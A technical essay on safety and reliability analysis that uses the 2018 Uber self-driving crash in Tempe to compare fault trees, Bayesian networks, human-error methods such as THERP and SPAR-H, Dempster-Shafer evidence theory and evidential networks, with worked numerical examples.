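On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car belonging to Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo SUV, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

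| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | What the software predicted or did | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | Looking down, since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane | Looking down |
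| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Other | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | | Starts to steer |

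The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when the radar first detected the woman, and at 39 mph (63 km/h) just before it hit her. The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

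Uber deliberately built in the one-second braking delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software waited whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than a set limit, and it gave the operator no warning when the wait began. When the wait ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard to soften an impact.

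The operator was supposed to cover these gaps. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the driving time on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. In the almost three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, seven times for at least three seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

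### The crash as a fault tree

A simple fault tree for the crash could look like this:

- **Car hits a crossing pedestrian** (AND gate: all three of the following)
  - The automated driving system does not avoid the pedestrian (OR gate)
    - A sensor or computer fails
    - The software predicts the pedestrian's path wrongly
  - Volvo's own emergency braking does not prevent the collision
  - The operator does not act in time

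The first basic event did not occur. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure on the trip, and the NTSB ruled out the car's mechanical condition as a factor. An analyst who listed only broken parts would have found no path to the crash. The analyst would have needed to add the wrong prediction, a performance limitation. This didn't require unusual foresight, because Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered it.

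The tree is useful for the second branch. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled it whenever the car drove itself, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In the tree, disabling it removes one of three protections by setting the probability that the braking fails to prevent the collision to 1. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. If the chance of the braking failing to prevent such a collision were 3/20, leaving it on would have cut the risk by 85%. This estimate is rough because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the 20 variations were not a random sample of crossings.

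The tree leaves out the most in its third branch. The probability of the apparent basic event "the operator does not act in time" depends on the rest of the tree. According to the NTSB, research in settings from air traffic control to industrial monitoring has found that people are poor at monitoring automation, and notice its failures less often when these are rare. The NTSB calls this automation complacency. The test car's operator had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Better software would lower the probability in the first branch but probably raise the one in the third. An AND gate with independent inputs would represent only the first effect.

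The tree also leaves out timing. A one-second glance at a phone is usually harmless, but a five-second glance can be fatal if the car needs help during it. The chance of a successful takeover depends on how long the operator looks away, how quickly she understands the situation when she looks back, and how much time remains. At Tempe, the software waited for one second, which left the operator less time. A dynamic fault tree can require events to happen in a certain order, but it doesn't naturally represent a response that gets worse as the available time shrinks.

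Uber's decisions also fit the tree poorly. In the autumn of 2017 the company went from two operators per car to one, which let it put more test cars on the road. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. These choices made inattention more likely on every trip, whereas the events in a fault tree either occur or do not occur on a particular trip.

### Misuse and remote staff

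Watching television at the wheel is a violation of the rules, whereas THERP's tables mostly cover errors such as skipping a step or choosing the wrong switch. An analyst can add "operator uses phone" to a fault tree, and Uber had reason to. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. But its checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible infraction, so the 18 cases are not a measure of how common phone use was.

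Driverless cars raise a different problem because the people who help them may be somewhere else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one remote assistant serves 20 cars and each car needs help 1% of the time. If the cars' needs are independent, then when one car asks for help, there is a 17% chance that at least one of the other 19 needs it too. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights and raises each car's chance of needing help to 30%, that 17% becomes 99.9%. Some cars then have to wait, even if every car and the assistant are working properly. An analyst who entered "assistant does not respond" as a basic event with a fixed probability would miss this effect of demand.

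### Networks of performance-shaping factors

A Bayesian network can treat the conditions that affect people as variables with arrows leading to the person's performance. For a test car, whether the operator is watching the road could depend on whether anyone is monitoring the operator. The outcome of a takeover could then depend on whether the operator is watching and how much time there is. Here is such a table, again with invented numbers:

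| Operator | Time available | Operator does not act in time |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Long | 0.02 |
| Watching | Short | 0.20 |
| Not watching | Long | 0.50 |
| Not watching | Short | 0.95 |

Suppose the time available is long in 80% of cases. An operator who is watching the road then fails with probability 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.056, and one who is not watching fails with probability 0.59. If an operator who works alone and unmonitored watches the road 75% of the time, the overall probability of failure is 0.75 × 0.056 + 0.25 × 0.59 ≈ 0.19. If monitoring raises the time spent watching to 95%, the probability falls to 0.083.

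The network therefore includes a company's decision about supervision in the calculation. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators per car and installed a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds.

Engineers can use this without turning the whole fault tree into a network. Hybrid causal logic, developed by researchers at the University of Maryland, combines three kinds of diagram. A sequence diagram shows the order of events, fault trees explain how each event can happen, and Bayesian networks supply probabilities for basic events that depend on people, organisations or surroundings. The hardware stays in an ordinary fault tree with its minimal cut sets, and engineers add conditional probability tables only where they are needed.

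In the Tempe tree, the network would replace the fixed probability of "the operator does not act in time". Suppose the operator must intervene to prevent a collision in one in 1,000 encounters with crossing pedestrians, and Volvo's automatic braking is off. The chance of a collision per encounter is then 0.001 × 0.19 = 0.00019 with an unmonitored operator and 0.000083 with a monitored one.

Suppose that engineers make the software ten times more reliable. A fault tree with a fixed operator failure probability predicts that the collision probability will also fall tenfold, to 0.000019. But if the unmonitored operator comes to trust the car and watches the road only 50% of the time, the operator's failure probability rises to 0.32, and the collision probability falls only about sixfold, to 0.000032.

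In hybrid causal logic, the networks influence the trees but not the reverse, so the software's reliability can affect attention only if the analyst includes it as a variable in the network. If a variable affects two basic events, the analyst also has to evaluate the tree separately for each of the variable's states, as with rain and the two sensors.

### Where the human numbers come from

All the numbers in this network are invented, and the lack of real data is the strongest objection to replacing the fault tree. If nobody knows how often operators look away or how well they take over, switching to a Bayesian network does not provide that information. The nuclear industry still has this problem after decades of work. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the five dependence levels never had a documented basis.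 The THERP handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Most proposed alternatives have stayed at the research stage.

Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence from an experiment in which students operated a simplified nuclear plant simulator. For pairs of actions in a start-up procedure, they measured how much more often a student failed at the second after failing at the first. In the eight pairs they list, the degree of dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%, all above THERP's "moderate" level of 14%. This suggests that analysts who choose "low" or "moderate" may be too optimistic.

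The evidence is limited, though. Each pair had between 12 and 16 trials, and only one or two students failed at both actions. One of the 100% estimates comes from a single student. The calculation also assumes that each action has an error probability of 0.001 when nothing earlier affects it, which the researchers took from SPAR-H. One action in their table failed in 33% of trials, and using that rate as its baseline lowers the estimate for the first pair from 53% to about 30%. The researchers call the analysis preliminary.

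SPAR-H shows how much depends on an analyst's judgement. An analyst who rated every condition at Uber as normal would give the operator's action an error probability of 0.001. Another might decide that the operator had barely enough time (a factor of 10), a poor interface (10) and poor working practices (5). SPAR-H multiplies these to 500 and applies a correction that keeps the result below 1:

0.001 × 500 / (0.001 × 499 + 1) ≈ 0.33

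The two analysts use the same formula, but their results differ by a factor of more than 300. The second set of ratings would be easier to choose after the crash than before it.

The objection is right that a network doesn't supply data, and a network can make the shortage worse. The fault tree needed one probability for the operator, while the small network needs four for the takeover alone, plus the share of time the operator spends watching and the shares of long and short warnings. Gansch and Adee's example network doesn't help with this because it contains a camera and a classifier but no driver.

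The objection is weaker when applied to the choice of which data to collect. Uber could hardly have measured "the operator does not act in time" directly, because the car rarely needed emergency intervention. But it could have measured how often operators were watching the road, since it already had the footage. The NTSB obtained its 34% figure from 31.5 minutes of driving. A network with "watching the road" as a variable shows why that figure is useful and what it would change. The network also represents the link between better automation and worse attention, which cannot be seen in an average failure rate, no matter how much data is used to calculate it.

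The 34% would still be a poor estimate for Uber's operators in general. It describes one person on one trip, and investigators examined that trip because it ended in a death. From this evidence, an analyst could say little more than that an unmonitored operator watches the road between half and nearly all of the time. In the example network, a range of 50% to 95% gives a probability of a failed takeover between 0.08 and 0.32.

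## How evidence theory represents and combines incomplete knowledge

An analyst may know only that an unmonitored operator watches the road between 50% and 95% of the time. In a Bayesian network, the analyst has to enter a single figure or choose a distribution over that range. Evidence theory, also called Dempster-Shafer theory, lets the analyst keep the range. The statistician Arthur Dempster laid its foundations in 1967, and Glenn Shafer extended them in his 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*.

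### Masses, belief and plausibility

The theory starts with a question that has exactly one right answer. The frame of discernment is the set of possible answers. Denœux (2026) writes it as Θ in *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering*. For a single component, the frame could be {fails, works}.

The analyst then divides a total of 1 among sets of answers. The share that goes to a set A is its belief mass, m(A). The empty set gets nothing, because one of the answers must be right:

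m(∅) = 0 and Σ m(A) = 1, summing over all sets A within Θ

Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 used brake sensors. Ten have failed, 950 work, and the test is inconclusive for the other 40. For a sensor picked at random from this batch, the masses are:

- "fails": 0.01
- "works": 0.95
- "fails or works": 0.04

The last mass belongs to the pair of answers as a whole, and the engineer doesn't split it between them. Two sums then describe what the evidence implies about any set A:

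Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all sets B contained in A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B), over all sets B that share at least one answer with A

The belief in A, Bel(A), is the total mass that implies A. The plausibility of A, Pl(A), is the total mass that does not contradict A. For failure, the belief is 0.01 and the plausibility is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Plausibility also equals 1 minus the belief in the complement of A, here 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. The share of failed sensors is 1% if all 40 doubtful sensors turn out to work and 5% if they all turn out to have failed.

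The operator's range can be represented in the same way. A mass of 0.5 on "watching", 0.05 on "not watching" and 0.45 on "either" gives "watching" a belief of 0.5 and a plausibility of 0.95.

### Ignorance and an even chance

A probability of 0.5 can mean that an engineer has tested thousands of parts and half of them failed, or that the engineer has never seen the part. Evidence theory distinguishes these cases. The well-tested part has a mass of 0.5 on "fails" and 0.5 on "works", so the belief and plausibility of failure are both 0.5. The unfamiliar part has a mass of 1 on "fails or works", so the belief of failure is 0 and the plausibility is 1. When mass is assigned only to single outcomes, evidence theory reduces to ordinary probability.

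People assigning probabilities without evidence often treat all possibilities as equally likely. Denœux shows that the result depends on how they divide up the possibilities. If an engineer knows nothing about a part and lists its possible states as "works" and "fails", the part gets a 1/2 chance of working. Splitting "fails" into "fails open" and "fails short" lowers the chance to 1/3, though the engineer has learned nothing about the part.

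In Denœux's second example, an engineer knows only that a component's average lifetime is between 100 and 1,000 hours. If all values in this range are equally likely, there is a 9% chance that the average lifetime is below 182 hours. The engineer could equally well describe the component on a different scale, by its failure rate, which is between 0.001 and 0.01 per hour. If all rates in that range are equally likely, the chance of an average lifetime below 182 hours is 50%.

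In *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, Sentz and Ferson (2002) give an example closer to fault analysis, in which any of three components, A, B or C, could have caused a system failure. An expert on component A gives it a probability of 0.3 and knows nothing about B and C. Splitting the remaining 0.7 evenly would give B and C 0.35 each, which is more precise than the expert's knowledge justifies. Evidence theory allows a mass of 0.3 on A and 0.7 on "B or C". B's belief is then 0 and its plausibility 0.7. Sentz and Ferson also ask whether a 0.3 belief that A caused the failure commits the expert to a 0.7 belief that it didn't. If it doesn't, the 0.7 can go on "A, B or C", and A's plausibility rises to 1.

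A probabilist can answer that a distribution over failure rates, as in the framework for BMW's system, also separates the tested part from the unfamiliar one, but the lifetime example shows how much the choice of starting distribution can matter. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, Kutej and Rass (2026) identified about 370 publications and found that probabilistic methods still predominate in risk management. They consider evidence-based methods particularly suitable for epistemic uncertainty.

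Evidence theory can also require analysts to choose many values, because every non-empty set of answers can receive mass. A frame with three answers has seven such sets, and one with ten has 1,023. In practice, analysts usually give mass to only a few of them.

### Dempster's rule

Denœux introduces the combination of sources with the example of a car that has to classify an object as a pedestrian, a vehicle or something else. A first sensor indicates "pedestrian or vehicle", but there is a 10% chance that it is malfunctioning, in which case its output carries no information. The masses are therefore 0.9 on "pedestrian or vehicle" and 0.1 on the whole frame. This differs from assigning 0.45 each to "pedestrian" and "vehicle", because the sensor's output does not justify dividing the 0.9 evenly.

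A second sensor indicates that the object is not a pedestrian, and it works with probability 0.8. Its masses are 0.8 on "vehicle or something else" and 0.2 on the whole frame. If the sensors malfunction independently, Dempster's rule multiplies each mass of the first by each mass of the second and gives the product to the answers that both sets contain:

| | Second: vehicle or something else (0.8) | Second: whole frame (0.2) |
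|---|---|---|
| **First: pedestrian or vehicle (0.9)** | Vehicle: 0.72 | Pedestrian or vehicle: 0.18 |
| **First: whole frame (0.1)** | Vehicle or something else: 0.08 | Whole frame: 0.02 |

"Vehicle" now has a belief of 0.72 and a plausibility of 1, although neither sensor specifically identified a vehicle. "Pedestrian" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20. A car that used only belief to decide when to brake for a pedestrian would ignore that 0.20 plausibility.

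Now suppose that the second sensor indicates "something else", so that the sets "pedestrian or vehicle" and "something else" have no answer in common. The product of 0.72 falls on an impossible combination, in which both sensors work and contradict each other. At least one must be malfunctioning, so Dempster's rule discards the 0.72 and divides the remaining products by what is left, 1 − 0.72 = 0.28:

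- Pedestrian or vehicle: 0.18 / 0.28 ≈ 0.64
- Something else: 0.08 / 0.28 ≈ 0.29
- Whole frame: 0.02 / 0.28 ≈ 0.07

In general, the conflict K is the total of all products that fall on impossible combinations, and the combined mass of any non-empty set A is

m₁₂(A) = Σ m₁(B) m₂(C) / (1 − K), over all pairs B and C whose common answers are exactly A

An analyst can combine sources in any order and get the same result, and a source that puts all its mass on the whole frame does not change that result.

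Dempster's rule makes the result more certain when sources agree, which is sometimes wrong. Suppose two sources both assign the brake sensor masses of 0.01 for "fails", 0.95 for "works" and 0.04 for "either". Multiplying and summing the masses gives 0.0009 for "fails", 0.9785 for "works" and 0.0016 for "either", with a conflict of 0.019. Dividing by 1 − 0.019 then gives failure a belief of about 0.0009 and a plausibility of about 0.0025. This is reasonable if the sources are independent tests of one sensor, since both point strongly to a working sensor. But if they are two engineers estimating what share of such sensors fail, both think the share is between 1% and 5%, while the rule puts it at about 0.25% at most. Averaging the masses, one of the alternatives that Sentz and Ferson list, would preserve the engineers' shared estimate.

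### Two doctors who disagree

The best-known objection to the rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who introduced fuzzy sets. Sentz and Ferson trace it to his 1984 review of Shafer's book. Two doctors examine a patient. The first puts 0.99 on meningitis and 0.01 on a brain tumour. The second puts 0.99 on concussion and 0.01 on a brain tumour. The four products are:

- Meningitis and concussion: 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, impossible
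- Meningitis and tumour: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, impossible
- Tumour and concussion: 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, impossible
- Tumour and tumour: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The conflict is 0.9999. Dempster's rule divides the one remaining product, 0.0001, by 1 − 0.9999, which gives a belief of 1 that the patient has a brain tumour, even though both doctors considered it very unlikely.

In 1987, Ron Yager proposed leaving out the division and adding the conflict to the mass of the whole frame. In Zadeh's example, this gives 0.0001 to the tumour and 0.9999 to "any of the three". Sentz and Ferson call Yager's rule an epistemologically honest interpretation because it turns disagreement into ignorance instead of hiding it. However, the rule loses information. The doctors agreed only that a tumour was improbable, but its plausibility is now 1, slightly higher than the 0.9999 for meningitis and concussion.

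The result of Yager's rule also depends on the order of combination. Suppose a third doctor agrees with the first. If the analyst combines the two disagreeing doctors and then adds the third, meningitis receives 0.99. If the analyst combines the two agreeing doctors and then adds the dissenter, "any of the three" receives 0.98. Yager's own procedure avoids this by multiplying the masses of all three doctors together and moving the conflicting mass to "any of the three" only at the end. Almost all the mass then goes to "any of the three", so the result does not reflect the two-to-one majority for meningitis.

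Several other treatments are possible. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's disjunctive rule assumes only that at least one source is right, so it gives each product to all the answers that either source allows. Discounting, which Shafer himself proposed, reduces a source's masses before the combination. If a source is reliable with probability α, the analyst multiplies its masses by α and moves the remaining 1 − α to the whole frame. The results for Zadeh's patient differ greatly:

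| Method | Tumour: belief to plausibility | Meningitis: belief to plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 1 to 1 | 0 to 0 |
| Yager's rule | 0.0001 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Disjunctive rule | 0.0001 to 0.02 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Averaging | 0.01 to 0.01 | 0.495 to 0.495 |
| Dempster's rule, each doctor 99% reliable | 0.015 to 0.020 | 0.490 to 0.495 |

The figures for concussion are the same as those for meningitis. The original result is fragile, since a 1% doubt about each doctor reduces the belief in a tumour from 1 to 0.015 (last row).

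### Is the rule wrong, or the inputs?

Defenders of Dempster's rule start from that last row. By giving concussion no mass, the first doctor declares it impossible, and the second does the same for meningitis. If both are completely reliable, a tumour is the only diagnosis left. The conclusion is absurd because nobody should treat two such doctors as completely reliable. Denœux states that the rule is appropriate when the sources are independent and reliable and the frame is correct, and that high conflict may be a sign that one of these conditions does not hold.

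*Zadeh Example*, a worked example for an R package, models the patient differently and gets the same figures as the disjunctive rule. Haenni also argued that Zadeh's case is misleading. Jean Dezert and Florentin Smarandache replied in *DSmT* that Haenni had solved a modified example and left the original unresolved.

Zadeh argued that some evidence should not be combined at all. His paper *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986) restated the theory in terms of database tables. *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013), a paper from the 1980s that later went online, argues that two sources are combinable only if a table without contradictions exists. In one example, the table has a row for each of 100 patients and a column for each of two doctors. The first column must contain "meningitis" 99 times and "tumour"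 once, and the second "concussion" 99 times and "tumour" once. At least 99 rows contain a contradiction however they are arranged, so the two doctors' evidence is not combinable.

Their test would have ruled out the calculation for the two doctors, but it is very strict. In another of their examples, one source puts 2/3 on one answer and 1/3 on another, and the second source reverses these masses. This pair also fails, as does any pair of sources that spread their mass over single answers in different proportions. Few pairs of real sensors would pass. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, built a different table model, in which Zadeh's restriction does not limit the use of Dempster's rule.

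Dezert and his colleagues don't accept that discounting is enough. In *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* they object that analysts have no theory for deciding beforehand how much conflict is too much. They have also found an example in which the amount of conflict doesn't reveal a problem. One doctor assigns a mass of 0.6 to disease A and 0.4 to "A or B". The other assigns some mass to "A or B", some to disease C and the rest to "A, B or C". Dempster's rule returns the first doctor's masses unchanged, whether the second doctor gives C a mass of 0.1 or 0.9.

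The cause is again a source that declares an answer impossible. The first doctor rules out C, so any belief the second doctor assigns to C is treated as conflict and discarded. If the first doctor is only 99% reliable and the second assigns 0.9 to C (and 0.05 to each of the other two sets), C ends up with a belief of about 0.08, so the second doctor's opinion now has a small effect.

In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han tried to settle the question with an electronic circuit. They used a version of Zadeh's example with masses of 0.9 and 0.1, which they represented as currents through three lamps. The first half of the circuit sent about 32.5 milliamps through lamp A and 3.6 through lamp C. The second half sent the same currents through lamps B and C, respectively. With both halves on, lamps A and B each carried about 45% of the total current and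 lamp C about 10%, whereas Dempster's rule gives 100% to C. They concluded that the rule does not match how sources combine in nature.

That conclusion seems too strong. Currents that flow into the same lamp add up, so the circuit calculates an average and was bound to match the averaging rule. This match doesn't show that averaging is the right way to identify the true diagnosis among three. If two witnesses each rule out a different suspect, their separate statements are more useful than an average of them.

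The defenders are probably right about the arithmetic, since the strange results follow from premises that no careful analyst would accept. But it is easy to write down a zero without meaning "impossible", and the combined masses don't show how much the sources conflicted, so a certain result looks the same whether K is 0.9999 or 0. An engineer who uses Dempster's rule should at least report K beside the result and check how much the result changes when each source is treated as slightly less reliable.

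### What a belief of 0.01 means

People disagree about what belief and plausibility mean even when there is only one source of evidence. *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs* (2013), by Fagin and Halpern, distinguishes two interpretations. In one, belief and plausibility are the lowest and highest probabilities compatible with what is known. In the other, Shafer's, they describe the strength of the evidence and aren't limits on any probability.

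Sentz and Ferson use the first interpretation when they write that the precise probability lies between belief and plausibility. This is safe for the brake sensors because each of the 40 doubtful sensors either works or doesn't, so the share of failed sensors in the batch must lie between 1% and 5%. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, by Halpern, confirms that every belief function gives the lower limits of some family of probabilities. However, some families of probabilities have limits that no assignment of masses can reproduce.

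*Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990) gives an example that matters for networks. Suppose a detector finds pedestrians with probability 0.9 in dry weather and 0.7 in rain, and nobody knows how often it rains. The overall probability must lie between 0.7 and 0.9. However, a common way of encoding the two rules as masses and combining them gives detection a belief of only 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and a plausibility of 1. Pearl, who developed Bayesian networks, considered this a major shortcoming because much expert knowledge takes the form "if this, then probably that".

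His second objection is that the limits can stop being limits once new evidence arrives. He uses a puzzle about three prisoners, which works equally well with three sensors. Exactly one of A, B and C is faulty, each with probability 1/3. A diagnostic program names one of B and C as healthy, and never names a faulty one. If C is faulty, it must name B. If A is faulty, it can name either, and nobody knows how often it chooses B. Call that unknown share q. When the program names B, the probability that A is faulty is

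(q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = q / (1 + q)

The probability of A after the report lies between 0 and 1/2, depending on q. Dempster's rule gives A a belief and a plausibility of 1/2, so the interval disappears although nobody has learned anything about q. The result is also 1/2 if the program names C, so A's belief rises from 1/3 to 1/2 before anyone has read the report. Pearl points out that someone acting on such beliefs would pay for useless information. Fagin and Halpern define a different way of updating, which keeps the lowest and highest probabilities and so gives 0 to 1/2 here. Pearl notes that intervals of this kind tend to become too wide to be informative.

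Pearl interprets belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim. In Denœux's example, the first sensor has a 0.9 probability of working. If it is working, it proves "pedestrian or vehicle"; otherwise it proves nothing. Pearl doubts that engineers usually want this quantity. When a circuit breaks down, they want to know the probability that a component is faulty, not the probability that the evidence leaves no other explanation. In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, he repeated that belief functions need extensive experimental and theoretical study before anyone can apply them safely.

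His point about diagnosis is good, but it is weaker for a safety argument, where the engineer has to show that the evidence rules out a hazard. The plausibility of the hazard is the probability that the evidence doesn't rule it out.

The interpretation determines what a safety engineer can claim from a belief of 0.01 and a plausibility of 0.05. If the masses come from the 1,000 tested sensors, the engineer can claim that between 1% and 5% of them had failed. A claim about all sensors of that type needs wider limits, because another sample would give slightly different counts. The standard error is about 0.3 percentage points at the lower limit and 0.7 at the upper.

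If the masses are one expert's judgement, the engineer can claim only that the expert's evidence supports failure to degree 0.01 and leaves it possible to degree 0.05. These degrees aren't failure rates, and they can't show that a component meets a target such as one failure in 100 million hours. The engineer can still use them to decide what to test first. A component with a failure interval of 0.01 to 0.40 needs testing more urgently than one with 0.01 to 0.05, even though the belief is the same. In *Fault and Event Tree Analyses for Process Systems Risk Analysis*, Ferdous, Khan and colleagues (2011) chose evidence theory for expert estimates in chemical plants because it can represent experts' ignorance and disagreement.

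After two sources are combined with Dempster's rule, the resulting interval can no longer be read as bounds on the observed failure rate, even if both sources started from real counts. For example, if two laboratories each test 1,000 sensors and get the same counts, their results might show that between 1% and 5% of the 2,000 sensors failed. Dempster's rule combines these results into an interval of 0.09% to 0.25%. An engineer who reported that interval as a failure rate would understate even the confirmed failures by a factor of at least four.

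## Evidential networks: belief masses passed through a system model

An engineer who knows that a sensor's failure probability is between 0.01 and 0.05 still has to work out what this means for the whole car. The simplest way is to keep the ordinary fault tree and change only its inputs.

### Running the fault tree twice

Suppose a car has two such sensors, which fail independently, and it misses obstacles only if both fail. The engineer calculates the AND gate once with the lower values and once with the upper values. The probability that both sensors fail lies between 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If the car needs both sensors, an OR gate gives a failure probability between 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 and 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975.

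Two calculations are enough because an extra failure can never prevent the top event in a tree made of AND and OR gates. A simulated trip can draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each component and count the component as failed if the number is below its failure probability. Raising a failure probability while keeping the same random numbers may make some working components fail, but it never makes a failed component work, so every simulated trip that ended in the top event still does. The top event is therefore least likely when every input is at its lower limit and most likely when every input is at its upper limit.

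Carrying whole intervals through the arithmetic is riskier because the OR gate formula, p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, contains each probability twice. Interval arithmetic subtracts the largest product from the smallest sum and the smallest product from the largest sum, which gives 0.0175 to 0.0999. This is wider than the true range because each bound uses both 0.01 and 0.05 for the same sensor.

A similar problem arises when one basic event feeds several gates. *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) gives a gate-by-gate method that works only for trees without such shared events. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (Dang, Peterseim and colleagues, 2025) proves that evaluating the complete tree at the two ends of the input intervals is exact even with shared events, as long as the basic events are independent. An engineer can therefore use any existing fault tree program.

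Their theorem covers fuzzy fault trees, whose inputs are fuzzy numbers. A fuzzy number gives each value a degree of membership between 0 and 1. "About 0.3", for example, might have degree 1 at 0.3 and fall to 0 at 0.29 and 0.31. The values with at least a given degree form an interval, so a fuzzy number is equivalent to a set of nested intervals. The engineer picks a number of levels, say ten, and evaluates the tree twice at each level. Dang and colleagues did this for 125 randomly generated trees with an average of 239 nodes, and each tree took less than three seconds.

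One of their small examples is a road trip that fails if both the phone and the car fail, where the car can fail because of its engine or battery. With failure probabilities of 0.8 for the phone and 0.1 and 0.4 for the two car parts, the trip fails with probability 0.368. If each input could be up to 20% lower or higher, the trip's failure probability ranges from 0.24 to 0.52.

The two-run method gives the wrong range when a failure can prevent the harm. Suppose the harm is a needless emergency stop, which happens if the detector reports an obstacle that isn't there and the emergency braking is working. The detector makes such a report on 1% to 5% of trips, and the emergency braking is not working on 10% to 60% of them. The lower values give 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 and the upper values give 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. But the true range is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 to 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. To find it, the engineer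 must pair the lower limit of one input with the upper limit of the other.

### A chemical reactor with uncertain inputs

Ferdous and colleagues tried fuzzy numbers and evidence theory on the fault tree of a chemical reactor. The reaction runs out of control if both the cooling and the protective system fail. The cooling fails if the pump breaks, the line is blocked or there is a lack of water. The protective system fails if its dump valve sticks or both of its automatic trips fail. If each basic event is given a single probability, the top event has a probability of 0.00032.

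In the evidence-theory version, two experts assigned masses to each basic event. If the basic events are independent, combining the experts' masses with Dempster's rule puts the probability of the top event between 0.000034 and 0.00062. Yager's rule, which treats the experts' disagreements as ignorance, raises the upper limit to 0.0039.

The fuzzy version uses a rating scale that is too coarse for rare failures. An expert rates each basic event with a phrase, and the lowest rating, "very low", stands for a fuzzy number that runs from 0 to 0.05 and peaks at 0.025. That peak is 25 times the dump valve's original probability of 0.001. The fuzzy result for the top event peaks at about 0.013, roughly 40 times the original result.

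Ferdous and colleagues also allowed the basic events to depend on one another. Their formula for an AND gate is

P(A and B) = [d + (1 − d) × P(A)] × P(B)

The part in square brackets is THERP's formula for human dependence. With strong dependence, the upper limit for the runaway reaction rises from 0.00062 to 0.12.

That limit is too high, because a runaway reaction requires the protective system to fail, and an AND gate's output can't be more likely than either of its inputs. The experts' combined masses give the protective system's failure a plausibility of at most about 0.005, however strongly the system's parts depend on one another. The figure of 0.12 is the plausibility that the pump fails. When dependence is complete, d is 1 and the formula reduces to P(B), which is correct only if B is the less likely event. Dependence could still raise the upper limit about eightfold, not 200-fold,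 so it matters as much as the experts' disagreement.

### Components that work, fail or do "either"

Evidence theory can also be applied inside the system model. According to Aguirre, Sallak and Schön, in *Transferable Belief Model for incorporating failure dependencies in reliability analysis*, in 1991 Guth proposed fault tree tables with the values true, false and unknown. Because industrial engineers had few tools for this kind of calculation, *Bayesian Networks Implementation of the Dempster Shafer Theory to Model Reliability Uncertainty* proposed running evidence theory in a program built for Bayesian networks. Simon, Weber and Evsukoff (2008) developed the idea in *Bayesian networks inference algorithm to implement Dempster Shafer theory in reliability analysis*, and the result is called an evidential network.

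The method has four steps:

1. The analyst turns each component's interval into masses. The lower limit of the failure probability goes on "fails", 1 minus the upper limit goes on "works", and the gap between the limits goes on "either".
2. The component becomes a variable with three states, and the analyst enters the masses where the program expects probabilities. This works because masses also add up to 1.
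3. Each gate becomes a table with a row for every combination of its inputs' states.
4. The program calculates the system's masses, which give the belief and plausibility of failure.

"Either" doesn't mean that a component half works. The component does one or the other, and the analyst doesn't know which.

The two sensors get the same masses as the tested brake sensors, and the AND gate combines them like this:

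| | Sensor B fails (0.01) | Sensor B either (0.04) | Sensor B works (0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensor A fails (0.01)** | Fails: 0.0001 | Either: 0.0004 | Works: 0.0095 |
| **Sensor A either (0.04)** | Either: 0.0004 | Either: 0.0016 | Works: 0.038 |
| **Sensor A works (0.95)** | Works: 0.0095 | Works: 0.038 | Works: 0.9025 |

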